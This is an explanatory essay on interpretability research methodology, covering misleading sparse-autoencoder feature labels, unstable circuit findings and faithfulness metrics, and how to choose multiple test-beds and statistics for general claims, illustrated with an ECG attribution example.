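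### Do sparse autoencoders solve this problem?

Many researchers have moved from studying single neurons to studying the features of sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate the meanings that a neuron mixes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that these features can mislead too. One feature in Google's Gemma-2-9B had the automatically generated description "mentions of living rooms". It separated English sentences that contained "living room" from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French.

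The researchers then translated "living room" into 15 languages. The feature was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one, so "the English phrase 'living room'" would be a better label. The original label was too broad, and a test in one other language was enough to show this. The feature didn't take on a new meaning in French, as neuron 221 did in each new collection. The researchers examined this feature because a probe that relied on it had failed, so the example doesn't show how common such labels are.

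Another feature in the same study separated AI-written text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI-written texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. A second dataset where both kinds of text ended the same way would have shown whether the feature detected anything else.

Claims about single neurons may also be more reliable when they are narrower. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that make one particular next word more likely, using prompts from at least two kinds of text for each neuron. This is a sensible precaution, but it covers only the prompts that activate the neuron most strongly, and the neuron might behave differently at ordinary levels of activation.

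### An explanation that fits only familiar inputs

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for example by keeping only the directions along which the activations vary most. If the simplified network still gives the same outputs, they treat it as a good approximation of the original. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the approximation also holds on unfamiliar inputs.

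They trained small transformers to complete sequences of brackets. After "( [ ]", for instance, the next closing bracket has to be ")". To get this right, a network needs to keep track of depth, meaning the number of brackets still open. The training data contained 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. The researchers then tested the networks on three kinds of new sequence:

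- sequences with a familiar arrangement of opening and closing brackets but different bracket types;
- sequences with an arrangement that never appeared in training;
- sequences with brackets nested more deeply than in training.

The full networks were almost perfect on familiar and unfamiliar arrangements, and were right about 75% of the time on deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the numbers that determine which earlier bracket the second attention layer attends to. With four dimensions left, the simplified networks made nearly all the same predictions as the full ones on familiar arrangements of brackets, but their predictions often differed on unfamiliar ones. Even with eight dimensions, they did poorly on some sequences at depths 11 and 12 that the full networks handled well. A researcher who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated what the network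 had learned.

Suppose a network's activations contain two independent features, one with a variance of 9 and the other with a variance of 1. Keeping only the larger feature preserves 90% of the variance. If that feature determines every answer in the training data, the simplified network will look perfect there, but it will have to guess whenever the smaller feature matters. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a real case in which a network reduced to two directions still identified an easy feature perfectly, but needed at least four to identify a hard feature better than chance.

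Simplification can also make a network look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues restricted the attention layer to its highest-scoring bracket, the simplified networks matched the originals on familiar and unfamiliar arrangements and were slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. Someone who relied on the simplified networks would have missed some of the originals' mistakes.

The problem also appeared in a more practical task. The researchers trained larger networks to predict the next character in functions written in the programming language Java, then tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. One attention head seemed to help the network copy words from earlier in the function. For repeated words that the full network predicted correctly, the network with this head simplified made the same prediction 75% of the time on Java, but as little as 61% of the time on the other languages.

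A second test set would have revealed each of these failures, but only if the researcher chose the right one. Deeper nesting exposed the attention layer that attended to a single bracket, but unfamiliar bracket arrangements didn't. In the Java case, switching to a new programming language showed a clear gap, but deeper nesting didn't. The most useful second setting contains inputs that the full network still handles well but that require something the explanation leaves out.

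Friedman and colleagues point out that neuroscientists have had the same problem. Early studies of the retina used simple bars and grids. Later work with more natural images found cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background, which bars and grids alone could not have revealed.

### A score that depends on the measurement

A result can change even when the network, the task and the circuit stay the same. The published circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small has a faithfulness score of 87%, meaning that the correct name keeps 87% of its lead over the wrong one when researchers replace the signals from outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated the score while varying three choices:

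- whether to replace the output of whole components or only the signals along particular connections;
- whether the replacement is an average over many prompts or comes from one other prompt;
- whether to make replacements at every word position or to keep the circuit's signals only at the positions its discoverers specified.

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Replacing connections while respecting the specified positions comes closest to the original claim about the circuit. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit typically favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

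Even the order of averaging and dividing can change the result. Suppose the correct name leads by 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another in the full model, and by 3.0 and 0.5 in the circuit. Averaging the leads first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. The original study averaged the leads first. When Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt, the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent on some of them. A circuit can therefore have a good average score and still behave nothing like the model on some prompts.

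The choice of replacement can also change which circuit is correct. The compiled program that calculates the fraction of x's has a connection that carries only token positions to an attention head. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing this signal with the one from another prompt changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros removes information the program needs. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit but tested search methods that take replacements from other prompts, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to match the replacements and adapted two of the three methods to search for connections. All three then found the circuit perfectly.

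A second kind of replacement would have shown that the 87% score depends on the test as well as the circuit. It would not have settled which score is right, because that depends on the question. Replacing activations with zeros tests whether the circuit also contains whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while replacing them with averages over similar prompts tests only how it chooses between names.

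### Does the same search find the same circuit twice?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied the prompts and the settings used to search for a circuit. They studied GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2 with one billion weights on three tasks: the indirect-object task, matching a verb to a singular or plural noun, and naming a year later than a given one. For each network and task, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset and allowing repeats, which left out about 37% of the original prompts on average. They ran the search on each dataset and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them.

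The average overlap was 0.561. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Overlap was higher with newly generated prompts (0.790) and with reworded ones (0.799). But the verb task had no reworded prompts, so the averages don't cover exactly the same tests.

Changing the search settings could have a larger effect. On the task with years, two searches with different settings in the instruction-tuned Llama model found circuits with 10 and 28 connections. Each circuit matched the full model's answers on about 80% of prompts, but they shared only three connections. A researcher who ran only one of these searches could have presented its result as the mechanism behind the behaviour.

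Some of this instability comes from real differences between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error would be 5% of the mean. Connections with large effects would stay in the circuit, but those near the cut-off could easily be included with one set of prompts and excluded with another. The faster estimates that most researchers use are noisier, with a standard deviation that often exceeds the mean.

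Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. A low score is a useful warning sign, but the score counts every connection equally, so a circuit could fail because its minor connections vary even if its most important ones appear every time.

### Shared mechanism or shared numbering?

The way researchers compare two circuits can also create a finding. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary transformer with circuits from one with 75% of its weights at zero. For each circuit, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections.

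The way software breaks ties can make two models appear to use much the same heads. On proofs that both models solved, the two models' lists of heads had an average overlap of 0.666. But many heads had equal scores, and the software chose between them by their position in a fixed list, so it favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores were unchanged.

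When groups of connections were compared instead of heads, the overlap was 0.163, while a random baseline that took the groups' scores into account gave 0.155. Neither comparison is good evidence that the two models share a mechanism.

The relative size of circuits can be reproducible even when their individual components are not. In the same experiments, Sheng and Fu compared three ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning and ranked them by the share of the network's components in the circuit. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the search or represented the attention heads differently.

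In this case, changing the tie-breaking rule revealed more than any other second setting, and it required no new model, prompts or search. Researchers who report overlap should also report the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline, since an overlap of 0.666 is hard to interpret without them.

### An advantage that disappears

A method can also look useful because researchers tested it on data similar to its training data or compared it with a weak alternative. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for an advantage of sparse autoencoders over other methods.

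The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to a language model, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The team trained some probes on sparse autoencoder features and ordinary linear probes directly on the model's activations, then tested both on new jailbreaks. They had hoped that a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. The linear probes were nearly perfect, and the autoencoder probes did worse. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders.

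Testing only on familiar jailbreaks could not have shown whether the autoencoder probes generalized better than ordinary probes to new ones. Leaving out the ordinary probes would have been even more misleading, because a reasonably accurate autoencoder probe would have looked like a success.

In an online discussion of the report, Marks, who worked on the hidden-goal experiment, objected that this is a poor test of autoencoders, because a probe restricted to a few features might not generalise better than an ordinary one even if the features described the activations perfectly. Marks said a fairer test would let people read the feature descriptions and exclude the irrelevant features. A member of the team replied that the decision also rested on other failures, and that such a large gap suggested the autoencoder had not found the right concepts.

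Marks is right that the experiment doesn't show whether the features describe the network correctly. An autoencoder also loses some information, which puts its probes at a disadvantage. But the result counts against using autoencoder probes as detectors, at least in the form the team tried.

### From one dataset to 113

Kantamneni and colleagues tested the same hope much more widely, collecting 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. They compared autoencoder probes with five ordinary kinds of probe on activations from Gemma-2-9B, and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

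Their main test imitated someone who has several methods available:

1. For each dataset, choose the ordinary probe that scores best on validation data.
2. Measure that probe on separate test data.
3. Repeat the choice with autoencoder probes added to the options.
4. Check whether the test score improves.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Autoencoder probes also did not improve results on average when training data were scarce or one answer was much more common than the other. They often generalised worse than logistic regression, a simple linear method, on eight datasets with altered test data, such as translated sentences or names with changed spelling.

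Using a single dataset, Bricken and colleagues found a small advantage for autoencoder probes over ordinary ones. In later tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, autoencoder probes beat ordinary ones on only 2.2% of datasets. One explanation they suggest for the difference is that the earlier dataset was one of these exceptions, but they couldn't check because they had no access to it.

The other possible reason is a weak baseline. Bricken and colleagues represented each feature and each original activation by its highest value in the text, which works well for features but poorly for activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave autoencoder probes the whole text and ordinary probes only the last token, the autoencoder probes did better on 19.6% of datasets. When ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through a method that learns which tokens matter, that share fell to 8.7%.

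Isolated successes can turn up when many research groups each try one setting, just as they can when one group tries many. If a method beats the baselines on 2.2% of datasets and 30 groups each test it on a different one, chosen at random, the chance that at least one group finds an advantage is about 49%. If only the successful groups publish, readers won't see the failures.

After a two-week research project, Kantamneni and Engels argued in an earlier blog post that autoencoders were useful for probing. The post now opens with a notice that the results have become much more negative. Ordinary probes also matched the autoencoder in the examples that first excited the two researchers, such as tracing the difference between AI-written and human text to punctuation.

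### What a single setting can establish

Despite these failures, some claims need only one setting. One good example is enough to show that something can happen. Othello-GPT showed that a network trained only on lists of moves can represent the board, and a failure to find such a representation in a chess model would not refute that. One example can also disprove a general rule. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined only BERT, but that was enough to show that the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly are not always a reliable guide to its meaning. Their study did not measure how often such sentences mislead in other models.

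Studying one system in depth can also produce methods that work on other tasks. To find the indirect-object circuit, researchers replaced the signal along one connection at a time and measured the effect on the model's choice of name. Miller and colleagues explain that Conmy and colleagues later extended and automated this approach, which made it possible to search for circuits in other tasks. A team that divided its time among ten tasks might not have studied any of them closely enough to develop the technique. Its later use is a good reason to fund detailed studies of single cases, though it doesn't show that the original circuit is correct.

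This defence covers claims about what is possible, counterexamples to general claims, new techniques offered for others to test, and precise descriptions of a single result. For example, "this circuit keeps 87% of the lead when we use these prompts and these replacements" remains true whatever other measurements show.

A finding from a single setting doesn't establish that a mechanism is common or that one method is generally better than another. It also doesn't establish some claims that sound specific but are general. "Neuron 221 detects questions about songs" refers to one neuron, but its truth depends on how that neuron responds to every sentence it might receive. Similarly, calling a set of components "the circuit" for a task implies that no other set would explain the behaviour equally well.

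A favourable result from one dataset may also fail to hold more widely. Kantamneni and colleagues found that many labels in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were probably wrong, judging by a majority vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, a single autoencoder feature was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels, which shows that such a feature can be less affected by bad labels. But when they flipped labels at random across all their datasets, autoencoder probes had no advantage on average.

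## How should a researcher choose a set of test-beds?

A researcher needs several test-beds to support a claim about more than one setting, and should make most of the choices before seeing any results. The procedure has seven steps. As an example, suppose a team has invented an attribution method for ECGs. The method replaces short windows of a recording with the same stretch of another recording, then scores each moment by the average change in the network's output when a replaced window covers it. The method does well on PTB-XL, and the team wants to claim that it works for time series in general.

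### 1. Write down the claim and its range

Saying that an interpretability method "works" can mean several things, which need different evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) distinguishes between claiming that two things occur together, that changing one changes the other, and that changing one would have changed the other in a particular case. Its example is a language model that refuses some requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, researchers can say that the layer carries information about refusal. If altering those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that the alteration affects refusal on the prompts they tested. They can't yet say they have found the refusal mechanism, or that the alteration will work on new jailbreaks.

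The ECG team wants to claim that its maps show which parts of a signal a network uses, meaning that changing those parts would change the network's output. Agreement with cardiologists can't establish this, so the team also has to change the signals and measure the effect.

A claim about "time series in general" is too vague to test, because it covers everything from heartbeats to share prices. A testable claim would be that the method is more accurate than Integrated Gradients at finding which time steps a network uses, for convolutional networks and transformers that classify regularly sampled series of up to 5,000 steps. This excludes forecasting and hospital records with irregular readings. If the team can't test part of the range, it should remove that part from the claim.

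### 2. Mix the sources of the reference answers

Reference answers come from how the test-bed was built, from experts or from interventions, and each source has its own typical errors. For example, the reference answers for three synthetic datasets could all be wrong in the same way if the networks use only part of each planted pattern. The table compares seven kinds of test-bed.

| Kind of test-bed | What researchers know exactly | Realism | Cost | Main weakness |
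|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Where they planted the signal | Low | Low | The network may use only part of the signal |
| Compiled network | The whole computation | Very low | Low, once the software exists | The weights are unlike those of trained networks |
| ECG | Little, though the waves have names and measurable sizes | High | Moderate | The network may use signs that doctors don't |
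| Chest X-ray | Where radiologists drew the outlines | High | High if radiologists have to draw new outlines | A poor match may be the fault of the method or the network |
| Board game | The full state of the board | Low | Low to moderate | Nobody knows in advance how the network represents the board |
| Language task | The correct answer and how the paired prompts differ | Moderate | Low for small models, high for large ones | The choice of altered prompt affects the result |
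| Planted behaviour | What the designers trained the model to do | Moderate | High | A planted behaviour may be easier to find than an accidental one |

Not every kind of test-bed suits every method. For example, a radiologist's outline of an abnormality on a scan can't be used to test a circuit. To support a broad claim, a researcher should choose test-beds with different weaknesses, so that no single flaw can explain all the results.

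The ECG team has already used PTB-XL to develop its method, so it needs other settings for the test. It could use five:

- synthetic series with a planted pattern, which Baer's software can generate;
- sleep EEGs in which experts have marked the spindles;
- three datasets from outside medicine, drawn by lot from a public archive, with the deletion test in place of a known answer.

A second ECG collection would help show that the method works on ECGs from other hospitals, but would add little support for the broader claim.

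The team also has to choose the networks. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) tests its method on a good variety of data, with ten synthetic and real datasets, but always uses a transformer. *TimeSliver* (2026) uses four types of network for its real datasets, but it retrains them on only the moments that a map ranks highly and reports the mean accuracy across the four types, which could hide poor results on one of them. The ECG team should train both a convolutional network and a transformer on every dataset, test the method on those same networks, and report the results for each type separately. If it used one type for some datasets and the other type for the rest, it couldn't tell whether a failure came from the data or the network.

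### 3. Check that the network uses the feature

In the synthetic series, the team should overwrite the planted pattern with fresh background and see whether accuracy falls. It should also insert the pattern into series from the other class and see whether the predictions switch. In the EEGs, it can flatten the spindles, flatten equally long stretches elsewhere, and compare the effects. The three archive datasets don't need this check, because the deletion test measures the network's own response.

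The team has to choose a pass mark in advance. It might require that removing the pattern lower the network's accuracy at least halfway to the level of guessing. If the network is normally 96% accurate and guessing would give 50%, accuracy would have to fall to 73% or below.

If a network doesn't pass, the team can correct the reference answer, train a new network on data without other clues to the label, or drop the setting. Any of these is reasonable before the team runs its attribution method. Afterwards, nobody can tell whether the team dropped a setting because the test was faulty or the result was unwelcome.

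### 4. Add random and simple baselines

Gevaert and colleagues' guidelines for comparing attribution methods begin with the choice of baseline. Random scores are the easiest baseline to beat, and an edge detector or an established method is harder. For time series, the equivalent of an edge detector is a filter that scores each moment by how steeply the signal rises or falls, without using the network.

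The team should compare the new method with random scores, the steepness filter and Integrated Gradients. Since the claim is about beating Integrated Gradients, wins should be counted against that baseline. But if the steepness filter does as well as the new method in some setting, a win there is weak evidence that the maps reflect the network.

The comparison with Integrated Gradients also has to be fair. Sarpong and Commey recommend several checks before treating a disagreement between two methods as real. Researchers should confirm that both methods explain the same output and score features of the same size, compare their baselines and their definitions of a missing feature, and measure how far each result is from a slower, more exact calculation. In one of their examples, Integrated Gradients with 200 steps along the path comes within 1% of the result with 2,000 steps.

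For the ECG team, the most likely source of trouble is how each method defines a missing feature. The team's method fills gaps with values from other recordings, whereas Integrated Gradients often starts from a flat line of zeros. That choice could explain part of any difference between the two methods' results. The team could measure how much by running Integrated Gradients with other recordings as baselines.

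### 5. Tune on one setting, then freeze everything

The team can use PTB-XL for tuning and try as many versions of its method as it likes, provided it puts equal effort into tuning Integrated Gradients. It then fixes the settings of both methods, the scores it will use, the values that replace deleted moments, the rules for excluding recordings, the list of test settings and what counts as a win in each.

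A researcher should also set pass marks before seeing the results. In their main experiments, Gevaert and colleagues fail a method on the scrambling check if its maps before and after scrambling have a rank correlation above 0.2, but in their worked example on ImageNet, the limit is 0.05. A method with a correlation of 0.1 would pass under the first limit and fail under the second, so a researcher who had already seen the results could choose whether it passed.

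The same worked example includes a way to choose scores that takes little compute. Gevaert and colleagues ran every score on 64 images and discarded the scores that ranked the methods too inconsistently from one image to the next. They then removed scores that largely duplicated each other, and used 256 images for the full comparison. The ECG team could do the same on PTB-XL. Different scores may duplicate each other on other datasets, since Gevaert and colleagues found that the correlations between scores varied strongly across four tabular datasets. Even so, the team should keep the same scores in every setting, because choosing new ones each time would give it another chance to find a flattering result.

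Some settings can't keep the same value across datasets. Suppose the best window on PTB-XL is 20 samples long, which is 0.2 seconds of a ten-second recording. On another dataset, 20 samples might cover an entire series or a tiny part of one event. The team should therefore freeze a rule, such as a window one-fiftieth the length of the series. If the method needs fresh tuning on each dataset, the tuning procedure becomes part of the method, and it can't use information that an ordinary user wouldn't have.

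### 6. Treat each setting as one piece of evidence

A test on 10,000 recordings from one collection is a test in only one setting. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) makes this point about comparing learning algorithms, where the sample size is the number of datasets, not the number of examples in them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, follows the same principle. Each agent attempts 100 tasks five times, but the benchmark bases its main margin of error on the variation between tasks, because repeated runs show only how much an agent varies on the same tasks.

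The simplest calculation is the sign test. Suppose the new method is no better than its baseline, so each has an even chance of winning in any setting. The probability that the new method wins in all of n independent settings is then:

p = 1 / 2ⁿ

This is 0.5 for one setting, 0.125 for three and 0.031 for five. By the usual standard of 0.05, five wins out of five is the smallest perfect record that counts as evidence of a difference. The test is one-sided, meaning that the researcher predicted which method would win. Without that prediction, the probability doubles to 0.0625. (Demšar's table of critical values accepts five out of five at the 0.05 level and describes the test as two-tailed, but that figure is correct only for a one-sided test.)

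A single loss makes a large difference, because the probability of winning at least four out of five settings by chance is 0.19. A researcher who expects one loss needs eight settings, where the probability of at least seven wins by chance is 0.035.

A win in one setting counts even if the advantage there isn't statistically significant. Demšar imagines an algorithm that beats another on all 1,000 datasets, but never by a significant margin. Counting only significant wins would give it none, even though it would be very unlikely to win every time by luck.

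The sign test ignores the size of each difference. Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks of the wins and losses separately. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper on a public collection of time-series datasets, also recommends it. With seven wins and one loss, the one-sided probability is 0.008 if the loss is the smallest of the eight differences, but 0.098 if it is the largest. The Wilcoxon test only makes sense if a larger difference means roughly the same thing in every setting, which may not be true if one setting uses overlap and another uses deletion. The ECG team's settings differ in this way, so the sign test is safer for them.

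### More settings or more records?

A researcher who wants to estimate the size of the advantage has to deal with two kinds of variation. Let b be the standard deviation of the method's true advantage between settings, and w the standard deviation between records within a setting. With k settings of n records each, the standard error of the average advantage is:

SE = √[b²/k + w²/(kn)]

Take b = 0.1 and w = 0.5 as illustrative values. For 10,000 records in one setting:

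SE = √[0.01/1 + 0.25/10,000] = 0.100

For 200 records in each of five settings:

SE = √[0.01/5 + 0.25/1,000] = 0.047

The second design has a tenth as many records as the first and less than half the error. Collecting ten times as many records in each of its five settings would reduce the error only to 0.045. A researcher who ignored the variation between settings would calculate an error of 0.005 for the first design, which is 20 times too small.

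The researcher has to estimate b from only five results, so a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors on either side of the average, compared with about 2 in a large sample. Here 2.8 standard errors is 0.13, so even an average advantage of 0.10 could be due to chance.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general formula for rankings of AI models on tasks such as browsing the web and writing software. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. For the same total number of tasks, the paper projects a reliability of 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with nine. The formula doesn't account for the time it usually takes to set up an extra benchmark, so a researcher with little time may have to use fewer.

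They also found that when a benchmark includes only a few scaffolds, even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise its reliability by at most about 0.10. A scaffold is the software that gives the models in these tests their tools and carries out their actions, and some models do better with one scaffold than another.

The type of network could have the same effect. If the advantage also varies between network types, with a standard deviation of a, then using m types adds a²/m under the square root in the standard error. With a = 0.1, the same five datasets and the same total number of records, the standard error is 0.111 for one type of network and 0.085 for two. If a researcher tested only transformers, adding more datasets would never bring the standard error below 0.1.

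### Researchers choose their settings

Both calculations assume that the settings are independent random draws from the range the claim covers. In practice this assumption fails, because researchers choose settings that are familiar, convenient or likely to suit their method.

Selective reporting can make a useless method look much better than it is. Suppose a team tries a useless method in ten settings, with a 50% chance of winning in each, and reports only five of the wins. The team will have at least five wins to report 62% of the time, but readers will calculate a probability of only 0.031 that a useless method would win all five reported settings.

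Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, compared 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. By choosing four datasets that favored a given method, they could make 46% of the methods look like the best and put 77% in the top three. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. The figures may differ for attribution methods, but researchers who study attribution also choose their datasets.

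Publishing the list of settings before running the test prevents a team from hiding losses. Choosing datasets at random also prevents it from picking ones that suit its method. Neither step makes the settings a random sample of all time series, because an archive contains only the data that people happened to collect and share. Five wins are therefore weaker evidence for the general claim than the p-value of 0.031 implies.

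Settings can also be less independent than they look. Two ECG collections recorded with the same company's devices are closer to one setting than two, and so are two synthetic datasets from the same generator. A researcher who is unsure whether two settings are independent should count them as one.

### 7. Report the failures

Suppose the ECG team's method wins on the synthetic series, the EEGs and two of the three archive datasets. It loses on the third, which contains vibrations from a machine whose faults affect the whole recording. Four wins out of five don't support the claim about time series in general.

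The team can report four wins and one loss, and offer as a hypothesis the narrower claim that covers only time series with short, distinct events. This claim fits all five results and could well be true, since a method that hides one short window at a time may miss evidence spread over the whole series. But the team thought of it after seeing the results, so it needs new settings to test it. The team should also list any setting it dropped because the network didn't use the intended feature, and any difference between the two types of network.

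Readers also need enough detail to repeat the test. Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for attribution studies in 2026, but the field has not agreed on a standard. The last column shows entries the ECG team might give for PTB-XL.

| Item | What to report | The ECG team's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network, training data and the output explained | Convolutional network trained on PTB-XL; raw score for one diagnosis in one recording |
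| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any changes made for display | One moment across all 12 leads; signed scores, no smoothing |
| 3 | Baseline or reference | 100 training recordings drawn at random |
| 4 | What it means for a feature to be missing | Another recording's values replace the window |
| 5 | Path or sampling design | 2,000 random windows, each one-fiftieth of the recording |
| 6 | Mathematical guarantees | None that the scores add up to the output; an unused moment can get credit from its neighbours |
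| 7 | Approximation error and randomness | Correlation between maps from three random seeds |
| 8 | Result of the scrambling check | Rank correlation after scrambling, with a limit of 0.2 fixed in advance |
| 9 | At least one score for faithfulness and one for stability | Deletion score; largest change in the map after adding slight noise |
| 10 | Known ways the method can fail here | A filled window can create a heartbeat that no heart would produce |

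Items 3 to 5 are easy to overlook, but without them a reader can't tell whether a different map from another team contradicts this one. A completed checklist is short. Sarpong and Commey use one paragraph for a credit-risk model and another for an image classifier.

It covers how a researcher computed and checked an attribution, but not how far the result should apply. A study that makes a general claim should therefore also report the range of the claim, how and when the researchers chose the settings, and the result in every setting they tried.
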